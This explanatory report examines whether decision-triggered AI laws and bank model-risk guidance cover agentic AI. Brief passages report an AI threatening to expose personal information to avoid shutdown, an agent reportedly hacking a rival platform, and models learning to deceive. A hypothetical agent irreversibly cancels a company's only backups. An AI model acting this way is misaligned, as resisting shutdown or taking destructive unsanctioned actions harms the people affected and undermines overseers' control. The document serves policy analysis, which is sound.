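# What decision-centred risk frameworks miss about general-purpose and agentic AI

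## How AI rules came to be built around decisions

Many laws on artificial intelligence (AI) apply only when a system makes or influences a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a loan, offer a job or approve a tenancy. Lawmakers designed these decision-centred rules for software that scores, ranks or sorts people. Companies now also use AI that carries out tasks by itself, and lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how well the rules fit it.

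A bank's credit model, for example, takes in an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and returns one number, the estimated chance that the applicant will default. The bank uses that number to decide whether to lend. If the number is biased or wrong, a particular person is denied a loan and can ask why.

A company might give an AI agent access to its email, contracts and accounts and tell it to "cut our software costs". The agent reads the contracts, asks suppliers for discounts, and cancels services that look unused, including one that holds the company's only backups. Nobody has applied for anything, and the agent has not assessed anyone. The harm comes from an action the agent took, and some of those harmed may be customers who never knew the agent existed.

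### The basic terms

Both examples contain an AI model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses that term for a computer program that turns inputs into outputs, often after learning from data. An AI system is what people use, and it consists of one or more models plus parts such as a user interface or a content filter. The European Commission makes the same distinction in its published answers on the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law. At the bank, the model produces the score, and the system also includes the screen where a loan officer reads it.

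Unlike the credit model, which does one job, a general-purpose AI model can perform many different tasks competently, and other firms can build it into their own products. This is roughly how Article 3 of the AI Act defines it. The large language models behind chatbots are the familiar example. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that this phrase has no obvious boundary, and lawmakers have often set one by the amount of computing used in training.

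An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions it chooses itself, with limited human direction. Most current agents, including the imagined cost-cutter, run on a general-purpose model connected to software that lets it send messages or operate other programs. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over the goal ("goal autonomy"), which the human user keeps, from control over the means ("solution autonomy"), which the agent has. In the imagined case, the company set the goal of lowering costs, and the agent chose to remove the backups.

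The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it. The bank is a deployer, and the vendor that built its scoring system is the provider. The chain is usually longer for the agent, since one firm may train the general-purpose model, another may build the agent on top of it, and the company then deploys it. Reed and colleagues observe that nobody along such a chain has a complete picture. The model's developer knows its weaknesses but cannot know all its uses, while the company knows how it uses the agent but cannot know all the weaknesses of the underlying model.

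"Decision" is hard to define. Bygrave (2000), in *Minding the machine*, suggested that deciding about someone ordinarily means adopting a stance towards that person that is binding enough that the decision-maker is likely to act on it. A consequential decision is one with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, for example on credit, work, housing or care, though statutory definitions differ. An action is a step by which an AI system changes something outside itself, such as sending a message, running code or moving money. One event can be both. If an agent cancels a tenant's lease, it has acted, and somebody has also made a decision about the tenant. Cancelling a backup service is an action but, on most readings, not a decision about a person.

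A trigger is the fact that must hold before a rule's duties apply. It need not be a decision. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare three possibilities:

- **A use.** Texas's HB 1709, a bill under consideration until March 2025, would have applied to AI that makes decisions with a material impact on a consumer's access to services or opportunities.
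- **A property of the model.** California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, in its final form, cost more than $100 million.
- **A property of the company.** Ball and Ramakrishnan's own illustration is a developer that spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development.

The Texas trigger would probably not cover the software-costs agent. Whether the Californian trigger covered it would depend on which model the agent runs on. A spending trigger would apply to the model's developer but not to the company that gave the instruction.

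### From the French law of 1978 to the AI Act

The idea of regulating automated decisions predates modern AI. Djeffal (2020), in *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*, traces it to France's data protection act of 1978. A news report had revealed SAFARI, a government project to combine its records on citizens under a unique identifier, and the scandal eventually led to the act. The government's draft banned fully automated decisions by courts and public authorities, and parliament extended the ban to private bodies. French legislators had noticed "crime coefficients" in the United States. They worried that decisions would lose their human character and that officials would escape responsibility by deferring to the computer. The systems they were regulating were still a fairly distant prospect.

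Only a few countries followed until 1995, when the EU's Data Protection Directive obliged every member state to adopt a similar rule. Article 15 of the directive gave people a qualified right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Bygrave counted four conditions that all had to be met: there was a decision; it had legal or otherwise significant effects on the person; it rested solely on automated processing; and the processing evaluated something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work. Bygrave also noted that Article 15 was unusual because it formally regulated a type of decision, whereas data protection rules mostly govern the handling of data.

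The Commission had given its reasons while the directive was still in draft. It feared that people would lose any influence over institutions that judged them solely on their "data shadow", the image that stored records give of a person. It also feared that a computer's answer would look so objective that a human official might give it too much weight. Both worries concern people being judged, and Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's current data protection law, kept that focus. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, summarises the article as covering decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similar effects on an individual.

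By the 2010s the expected machines had arrived, and this kind of rule suited them fairly well. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The AI that concerned regulators then mostly predicted one outcome for one use. A developer would train a credit model on past loans with known results, then test how often it correctly predicted the results of other past loans it had not seen. Developer and deployer generally both knew what the system was for. Employers, lenders and landlords all used these products to make decisions, and the products raised much the same concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability.

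Lawmakers could therefore write common safeguards for different sectors. Wang and colleagues give as examples Colorado's AI Act of 2024 and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House document that set out expectations of notice, explanation and protection from algorithmic bias. US bank supervisors had issued guidance in 2011 on the risks of relying on faulty models, but their concern was the safety of the bank. Building rules around decisions makes sense if the feared harm is an unfair, unexplained or wrong judgement about a person. The harm then happens at the decision, the victim can be identified, and an organisation can be held to account.

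The EU's AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021, has a somewhat different trigger. Most of its substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Apart from AI in products already covered by EU safety law, a system is high-risk if its intended purpose (the use its provider says it is designed for) falls within listed uses in eight areas, including education and the administration of justice. Many of the listed uses involve decisions about people. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) stresses that an agent's classification depends on where it is used, not on how its developers built it. The Commission has since said that the estimate at the proposal stage was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

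Two later changes are relevant to agents. Legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models late in the negotiations. More recently, they postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*).

Legislators still draft AI rules around decisions. Colorado repealed its 2024 act in May 2026, when agents were already in wide commercial use, and replaced it with a narrower statute that is also triggered by decisions. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new duties apply to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, and they take effect in January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays them.

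### The argument in four premises

The case that such rules overlook something important can be put as four premises:

1. Decision-centred rules apply only when an AI output feeds a decision of a listed kind.
2. Some serious harms arise without any such decision.
3. No other rule requires anyone to prevent those harms.
4. The law therefore needs a further trigger.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, but people dispute how much the word "decision" covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan read the Texas bill as covering the small choices that lead up to a final one. On their reading, an employer who merely posted a vacancy on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm selects who sees the post. Much of what agents do to people would then already count as a decision. In 2000, Bygrave asked a related question, whether software makes a decision when it responds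 to a website visitor with no human involved, and thought the better view was that it could. Colorado's statute is narrower. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, it excludes administrative routing, workflow management and other routine matters, which puts the software-costs agent even further outside its scope.

Premise 2 is easier to illustrate than to prove, because it depends heavily on the word "serious". Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who pressed for them, and the business lost money. No single output explains the failure, which built up over a month of small actions. But the losses were trivial, as Gardhouse and colleagues say. Their more serious example, in which Claude threatened to reveal personal information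 to avoid a shutdown, took place in a simulated company. Reed and colleagues cite a less artificial example, a July 2026 report in *The Times* that a rogue OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some dangerous properties, such as a tendency to deceive, may form while a model is still in training, before anyone has used it to make a decision.

The sharpest disagreement is over premise 3, the claim that no other rule requires prevention. The Commission holds that EU law needs no separate category for agents because the Act's existing definitions of a system and a general-purpose model cover them, even though "AI agent" has no legal definition. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in an agent's design, and providers of the most capable models must take agentic use into account when they manage risk. Gardhouse and colleagues accept that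 most agents are AI systems under the Act. But they reply that an agent is not necessarily a high-risk system, and they see a risk that some systems with a significant effect on the world will escape the Act's core duties. They also describe draft Commission guidelines of May 2026 that would reduce that risk. Under the draft, a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in all the relevant materials. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if those materials showed such uses to be feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

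Law outside AI statutes also applies, including contract, tort and the rules of regulated industries. A regulated firm has always answered for its staff, and one could argue that it should also answer for its agents. Reed and colleagues doubt that this will work, because such regulation depends on people inside the firm being able to foresee and control the risks. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) makes the similar point for the UK that someone who deploys an agent may neither know nor intend what it does. Having to pay for damage is also different from having to prevent it. A customer who lost data with the cancelled backups might win compensation, and the threat of paying it might make the company more careful, but there could still be no rule that required anyone to act beforehand. Such a risk is a coverage gap, and premise 3 is that serious coverage gaps exist.

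Premise 4 does not follow from the other premises alone. A legislature that found a gap could add to its list of regulated decisions, or it could widen an existing regulator's remit to cover what agents do, which *From Turing to Tomorrow* suggests may be necessary in Britain. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that rules on use cannot deal with a model that deceives its own users. They want a new trigger, but they would attach it to large developers because they expect thresholds based on training compute to go out of date quickly. Wang and colleagues would generally keep the focus on applications and consequences. They allow triggers based on a model's technical properties only as a last resort, when rules on use are demonstrably impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and traceable to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Much of the disagreement between the two camps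 is about whether agents and frontier models meet that test.

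## What counts as a regulated decision

How much decision-centred rules overlook depends first on what the law counts as a decision. The wording varies from one statute to the next, but most of the disputes come down to four questions:

1. Is there an identifiable person whom the outcome affects?
2. Does the outcome belong to a listed domain, such as credit or employment?
3. Is the effect on that person serious?
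4. Did the system influence the outcome enough?

A bank's credit model passes all four. The software-costs agent fails the first, because it never assesses anyone.

Four instruments show how much definitions of a regulated decision can differ. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies across the EU. The leading ruling on it is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the bloc's highest court. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

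The two American instruments take effect sooner. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the state's 2024 act, covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. California's rules, issued by the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), have been in force since the start of 2026, but the CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025) gives businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

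| Instrument | Person | Domain | Effect | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Anyone whose personal data the system processes | No list | Legal or similarly significant | Solely automated, which can include a score that others rely on heavily |
| EU AI Act, high-risk list | Usually, but not for infrastructure | Listed uses in eight areas | Mostly presumed from the list | Presumed, unless the provider shows that an exemption applies |
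| Colorado SB 26-189 | Consumers, including employees and job applicants | Seven | On access, selection, pay or important terms | More than a minor factor, and it affects the outcome |
| California regulations | Consumers, including workers | Five | Mostly presumed from the list | Replaces human decision-making |

### Person, domain and effect

The first question is whether the decision is about a person or a company, a distinction that can be hard to draw. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude a system that rates companies' creditworthiness from their balance sheets from the high-risk list. The exclusion holds even if the lender also checks the finances of an owner who backs the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary of the credit.

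The AI Act also covers some systems that assess nobody. One of its eight areas is critical infrastructure, where it covers safety components used in road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other things. An AI controller that keeps the pressure in a water network within safe limits could therefore be high-risk, even though it makes no decision about anyone's loan or job. A separate route to high-risk status covers AI in products. The legal newsletter datalawgy explains in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that this route applies when an AI system is a product under listed EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside conformity assessment. The Act is thus only partly decision-centred, and critics who say that it ignores machines that act need to allow for this.

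Article 22 has no list of domains, and the lists in the other three instruments don't match. Suppose an insurer uses AI to price car insurance. Colorado's list includes insurance, although insurers subject to a separate state law on algorithms and consumer data count as compliant. The EU list covers pricing only for life and health insurance. California's draft included insurance, but the CPPA removed it, along with criminal justice and essential goods and services. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* says this was to make the rules simpler for businesses to implement, and that the agency may revisit the definition later.

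In California and the EU, the list largely determines whether an effect is serious. The European Commission's draft allows no separate assessment of how risky a particular system is, beyond the exemptions discussed below. Borderline cases still require a judgment about seriousness. For AI that manages workers, the Commission counts any act or omission by the employer as a decision if it materially affects the worker's position. Refusing a leave request counts and failing to promote someone can, but moving a lunch break within a shift does not. Similarly, Colorado's exclusion for routine matters does not apply if they materially influence someone's access to a job, a home or another listed good.

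### How much influence is enough

The instruments disagree most about influence, and especially about whether a human's involvement takes a system outside the rules.

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit information agency, had given the lender negative information about her. She asked the agency for the data it held on her and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its business partners, the lenders, made the actual decisions.

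The CJEU held that Article 22 still applied to SCHUFA. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a credit score. To assess the score's effects, they relied on the German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. Because the score played "a determining role" in lending, they treated producing it as a decision in itself.

The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so.

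So a score that humans nearly always follow can be a regulated decision under the GDPR. But according to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), the ruling depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave. The court did not say how often lenders must follow a score before it plays a determining role. If they overruled it in a third of cases, it would be unclear whether the score was a regulated decision, and the agency's legal duties would depend on how other companies used its scores.

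California's regulator, the CPPA, instead narrowed its definition. Its draft covered technology that "substantially facilitate[d]" human decision-making. After public comments asking for a narrower rule, the agency covered only technology that a business uses to make a decision without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom had also urged the agency to be careful not to stifle the AI industry, according to Bloomberg Government's *California’s ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*.

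The final rules define human involvement strictly. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, consider it alongside other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. A loan officer who approves every recommendation without reading the file does not meet this definition. An officer who reads each file properly does, even if they agree with the score 99 times out of 100, and the system is then out of scope. The rate of agreement matters only as evidence of how the reviewer works. The employment law firm Littler warns that this much involvement may not be practical when AI ranks thousands of online applicants for a few jobs, in which case the rules would still cover those systems.

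Colorado's act sets a lower threshold. An output "materially influences" a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people or narrowing the options. This applies even when a human makes the final decision, so a score that people nearly always follow is covered. The act exempts tools that only summarise or organise information for a human, provided they do not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. This exemption could be hard to apply to language models. A summary that leaves out an applicant's best reference may affect the outcome more than a score would, and it is unclear whether that summary contains an "inference". The attorney general can clarify "materially influence" by rule.

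Under the AI Act, human involvement does not affect whether a use is on the high-risk list. The provider can, however, claim an exemption under Article 6(3) for a system that does not materially influence decisions. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) reproduces the four grounds, any one of which is enough:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already completed.
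- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task.

Providers assess for themselves whether their system is exempt, but the Commission wants them to read the grounds for exemption narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts as procedural, but labelling documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" does not, because the label contains a judgement that may influence the official. The exemption is never available to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work.

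All these tests are easier to apply when a decision happens at one identifiable moment, and often it doesn't. Suppose a program discards 900 of 1,000 job applications without anyone looking at them, and a manager carefully reads the other 100 and decides on those. In their study of this kind of multi-stage profiling under Article 22, Reuben Binns and Michael Veale pointed out that an automated early stage can rule out outcomes however careful the human at the end is.

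The SCHUFA ruling helps with this problem because it allows an early stage to count as a decision in its own right. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, notes that Article 22 duties therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender. The European Commission's draft addresses staged systems more directly. It treats components as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision, so a provider cannot avoid the rules by splitting a ranking tool into modules that look harmless separately. The same principle applies to AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. A component can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and supplies nothing that materially influences the case. The law firm Gowling WLG takes this to mean that companies must assess multi-agent systems from end to end.

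### What people gain from the test

Once a decision is regulated, the person affected gains specific rights. For example, suppose a landlord in Colorado rejects a tenant based on an AI score. The landlord must have given notice of the system before using it, either directly or through a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of the refusal, the landlord must describe in plain language what was decided and what part the system played. The tenant can then ask for the name of the system and its developer, and for the types and sources of personal data it used. The tenant can also correct wrong data and request a review by a trained person who has the authority to override the decision and does not simply default to the system's output.

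These rights have limits. The landlord must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the tenant can correct facts but not the score. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and until 2030 a business will usually have 60 days to fix a violation before facing action. The repealed 2024 act also imposed duties on developers and deployers to avoid algorithmic discrimination, as Baker Botts' *Colorado Repeals and Replaces AI Act* recounts. Ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies.

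The GDPR is stricter in one respect, because the CJEU read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if the person never invokes it. An organisation may take a solely automated decision with serious effects only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. California gives people notice before use, access to an explanation of the outcome, and a right to opt out, with exceptions that include one for businesses offering an appeal to a human.

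The test also makes it fairly clear who is responsible. In Colorado, the deployer deals with the person affected, and the developer must tell the deployer about the system's intended uses, training data and known limitations. If someone sues for discrimination, the court divides fault between the two, and neither can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. The SCHUFA ruling likewise places the duty to explain a decision on the company that has the information needed to explain it.

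### A hiring agent that rejects nobody

Suppose a company tells an agent to "get five good candidates to interview by Friday". The agent searches professional networking sites, reads several thousand profiles, writes to 40 people and books interviews with the suitable ones who reply. It never formally rejects anyone, and a manager conducts the interviews and decides whom to hire.

The EU gives the clearest answer. The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tool that searches online platforms and produces a shortlist of candidates. Its examples of exempt systems include tools that schedule interviews or send emails acknowledging applications. An agent that does all of this is a single system with a recruitment purpose, so it should still count as high-risk even though some of its tasks would be exempt on their own. It does not have to reject anyone to count, because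 the Commission regards recruitment as starting when an employer identifies and attracts potential applicants.

This reasoning assumes that the provider intended the agent for recruitment, which is less certain for a general assistant. The draft is also about employers' tools, so a system that a jobseeker uses to find and rank vacancies falls outside the list, even though it may do very similar work.

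Colorado's statute is harder to apply. A consequential decision there includes an "action" relating to someone's selection for employment, and choosing 40 people out of thousands looks like selection. But the act excludes "search" and "routine scheduling". It does not define "search", but lists it with advertising, product recommendations and content moderation, which suggests that legislators had search engines in mind. The scheduling exclusion covers only routine processes that do not materially influence selection. The act probably covers the agent when it evaluates people to decide whom to approach, but not when it only retrieves everyone with a nursing licence.

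Even on that reading, the act's protections would do little for the people the agent passed over. The duty to explain arises only after an adverse outcome, meaning a decision that denies or restricts a person's access to something or selection for it. Someone whose profile the agent read and skipped never applied for the job and does not know it existed. The company may sincerely believe it denied that person nothing. A public notice on its careers page would not help either, because that person has no reason to visit it.

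In California, the outcome depends on which event counts as the decision. If the decision is the hire, a manager who properly reviews the candidates provides the human involvement, and the agent is out of scope. If the decision is the choice of whom to contact, no human was involved. The wording would partly support the company, because the CPPA deleted "access to" from the definition of a significant decision and excluded advertising to consumers.

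Whether Article 22 applies is also arguable. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of what the article covers. SCHUFA supports applying it if the agent's choice of 40 people in practice determines who can get the job. A company could reply that missing one unsolicited message does not significantly affect anyone, which would be true for most people on a networking site.

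In all four cases, the agent comes within the rules, if at all, because it selects people. Promising a candidate a salary that the company could not pay, or sending one candidate's medical details to another, would be harmful, and other law may well apply, but neither action would make the agent's work a regulated decision.

### Whether the test stretches to agents

Some privacy lawyers think automated-decision law is better suited to agents than AI statutes are. One reason Min gives in *The ADM moment*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP in November 2026, is that AI statutes check systems as they enter the market, while privacy law applies every time someone processes personal data. Privacy law can therefore cover what an agent does after release.

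Min's second reason is that AI statutes and automated-decision rules have different grounds for human oversight. The case for oversight under AI statutes weakens as AI becomes more accurate than the people checking it. Automated-decision rules are based on self-determination, so in Min's view they remain justified even when the machine is more likely to be right.

The hiring agent fits the first argument well. It processes personal data every time it reads a profile, whereas a provider under the AI Act classifies a system by its intended use before selling it. But the argument supports privacy law in general more than it supports the rules on decisions. The GDPR's principles on security and purpose limitation apply to all processing of personal data, while Article 22's protections apply only once there is a decision. An agent that deletes a factory's engineering drawings may process hardly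 any personal data, in which case neither the principles nor Article 22 would help much.

*Colorado's ADMT Act Pre-Rulemaking Asks the Wrong Questions About Autonomous Agents* (Nair, 2026) takes the opposite view. The article comes from Forkast, a news site that credits its work to "minds" and seems to be largely machine-written, so it carries little authority, but its argument can be judged on its merits. In June 2026 the state's attorney general published questions to prepare the act's rules, and according to Nair, none mentioned autonomous agents. Nair argues that requiring human review of what an agent does is "a category error" because the agent has executed an action, not influenced a human's decision.

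This is too strong as a reading of the statute. The Colorado General Assembly defined a consequential decision as "a decision, determination, or action" and placed human review after the adverse outcome. Neither the definition nor the placement of review requires a human to have been involved earlier. If an agent cancels someone's health cover by itself, a trained employee can still look at the evidence and restore the cover.

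The word "action" may broaden the act less than it seems to. The act applies only to systems that count as automated decision-making technology, and that definition covers only output used for "a decision, judgment, or determination" about an individual. It does not mention actions. A company could argue that an agent which does something to a customer without assessing them never meets the definition. The attorney general's rules could settle the point, but few people seem to have asked for that. Nair (2026), in *Colorado’s ADMT Comment Window Closes With No Industry Voice*, reports that no industry comment submitted between 15 June and 13 July argued for rules specific to agents.

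Nair's objection is more persuasive for actions that nobody can reverse. Reconsideration works for a refused loan because the bank can still lend the money. It works less well for the hiring agent because the interviews may be over and the job filled by the time anyone complains.

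## How sectoral rules manage model and operational risk

Financial regulators have long required firms to control their software in advance, including software that makes no decisions about people, because some errors may be impossible to reverse. A bank can reconsider a loan it refused, for example, but it may never recover a payment it sent to the wrong account. These rules directly test premise 3, the claim that nothing else requires anyone to prevent the harms that decision-centred rules miss. Some of them deal with model risk, such as relying on a credit score that is too optimistic, and others deal with operational risk, such as a program sending the same payment twice.

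### The 2011 guidance on models

Three federal agencies supervise American banks. The Federal Reserve is the central bank, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on models. Bankers usually call it SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The FDIC adopted it in 2017.

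The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines a model as a method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". Model risk is the potential for harm from "decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". Much as in the laws on automated decisions, the model leads to harm through a decision, but here it can be any business decision. If a model underestimates the losses on a bank's mortgages, managers may set aside too little capital, and the bank could fail in a recession even if nobody was wrongly refused a loan.

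The agencies attributed model risk mainly to errors in a model and to misuse of a sound one. A bank might misuse a model trained on salaried workers, for example, by applying it to self-employed people, whose incomes vary more. Misuse can also occur without the bank changing anything. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), the FDIC's version of the same text, gives the example of a shift in market conditions or customer behaviour that takes the model outside the environment its developers had in mind.

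The main safeguard was "effective challenge", which is criticism by people who understand the model, have no stake in its success and have enough authority to get it changed. The FDIC did not think a model's users could provide this challenge alone, because they are less likely to dispute results that favour them. For example, a lending team whose bonuses depend on the number of loans it makes has little reason to challenge a model that approves too many.

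### How a bank validates a credit model

Validation is the set of checks that a model performs as expected for the use the bank makes of it. Staff who neither built the model nor use it generally carry out the checks, or at least review them. The Federal Reserve described three elements:

1. To evaluate conceptual soundness, validators examine the design. They look at why the developers chose these variables and this method, and at whether research and data support the choice.
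2. Ongoing monitoring starts once the model is in use. Staff check that the software runs correctly and that colleagues use it as intended. They also check whether new products, customers or market conditions have made it out of date, and they may compare its estimates with those of another model.
3. In outcomes analysis, staff compare the model's forecasts with what actually happened. One form of this is back-testing, which uses a period whose data the developers did not use to build the model.

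A bank's model might give each of 10,000 borrowers a 4% chance of defaulting within a year, for a total of 400 expected defaults. If 460 borrowers default, the validators need to know whether the 60 extra defaults could be due to chance.

If borrowers default independently, the standard error of the total is √(10,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 19.6. The actual total is therefore about three standard errors above the model's prediction (60 ÷ 19.6 ≈ 3.1). If the model were right, a result at least this bad would occur once or twice in a thousand years of lending, so the validators would suspect the model.

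But borrowers do not default independently, because a factory closure or a rise in interest rates affects many of them at once. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is ρ, the variance of the total number of defaults grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of loans. A correlation of 0.001 makes that factor about 11 and raises the standard error from 19.6 to about 65. Sixty extra defaults would then be less than one standard error above the forecast, which is unremarkable. For reasons like this, the FDIC warned banks that a single statistical test is rarely enough.

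The validators would next try to find out where the extra defaults came from. Perhaps 1,000 of the loans were made through the bank's new website, and 100 of those defaulted when the model had predicted 40, while the other 9,000 loans produced the 360 defaults it predicted. The problem would then probably be the model's use for online applicants, and the bank could stop that use until it has better data. If the excess were spread evenly across all the loans, the model might still rank borrowers in the right order, and the bank could recalibrate it by raising every estimate by 15%.

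The bank is also supposed to set acceptable error thresholds beforehand, which makes it harder for managers to explain away a bad result. The method is slow, because a forecast about the next 12 months takes 12 months to check. It also depends on the model having one task and on every forecast eventually proving right or wrong, so it works poorly for models with no fixed task.

### What the agencies changed in 2026

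On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13. The law firm memo Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two texts in detail. The differences that matter most here are these:

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
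|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Only complex ones, without simple arithmetic or rule-based software |
| Model risk | Harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs | Financial harm associated with models, which may result from decisions |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Out of scope |
| Size of bank | Any, though the FDIC's version mostly spared those under $1 billion in assets | Mainly those over $30 billion |
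| Review of each model | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Departing from the guidance | Unclear consequences | No criticism for that alone |

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI models in a footnote, and the only reason the agencies give is that such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers older kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that estimates default risk, but not a chatbot that drafts letters or an agent that moves money.

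The line will be hard to draw in practice. A bank might use a language model to read a small firm's accounts and pass the figures to an ordinary credit model. The guidance covers the credit model but apparently not the language model, although a misread figure would produce a bad score just as a badly designed formula would.

The new definition of model risk suits agents better than the old one in one way, because it treats decisions as only one way harm may arise. But it is also narrower, because it refers only to "adverse financial consequences", while the 2011 text also listed damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve stopped including reputational damage in its examinations in June 2025.

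None of this binds banks. The 2011 guidance was formally non-binding too, but according to Sullivan & Cromwell it referred repeatedly to "supervisory expectations", which left banks unsure what would happen if they ignored it. The agencies now say that failing to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism, but they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk.

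The agencies also promised to revisit the AI they had left out of the guidance. According to the accompanying bulletin, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), they planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. More than seven months later, that request does not seem to have appeared.

### The general duties that remain

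Although the guidance excludes agents, the same footnote states that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. Sullivan & Cromwell conclude that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) makes the same argument to bankers.

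A general duty like this requires a bank to run itself safely, but no text specifies how often to test an agent or what the test should measure. The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that the job falls to every existing part of a bank's governance, from procurement to internal audit. It suggests that bankers check whether they could name the individual accountable for each AI agent in their critical processes without first making a phone call.

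The duty's value also depends on whether examiners enforce it, and the OCC and FDIC have made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the two agencies adopted standards meant to direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. These standards could make it harder for an examiner to require a fix when an agent has access to far more accounts than it needs but has so far lost no money. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to scrap the policies, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI-enabled risks.

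### Rules about what a firm does

Financial supervision covers operational risk as well as model risk. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of bank supervisors, defines operational risk as the risk of loss from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes strategic and reputational risk, and it does not mention decisions. If an agent cancels a bank's backups and the bank loses data, the resulting cost is an operational loss, just as if an employee had cancelled them.

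Because of this definition, banks must hold capital against operational losses. Under the Basel standards, the amount depends on the size of the bank's business and, for larger banks, can also depend on its losses over the previous ten years. Capital helps a bank survive a failure but does little for a customer whose records have disappeared. Preventing such failures depends on more specific rules.

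The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) contains such rules and has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial businesses. If the company with the software-costs agent were an insurer in Paris, DORA would require it to have a backup policy and test whether it can restore its data. It would also have to record, test and approve changes to its computer systems, keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers, and report major incidents to its supervisor. The insurer's board would have final responsibility.

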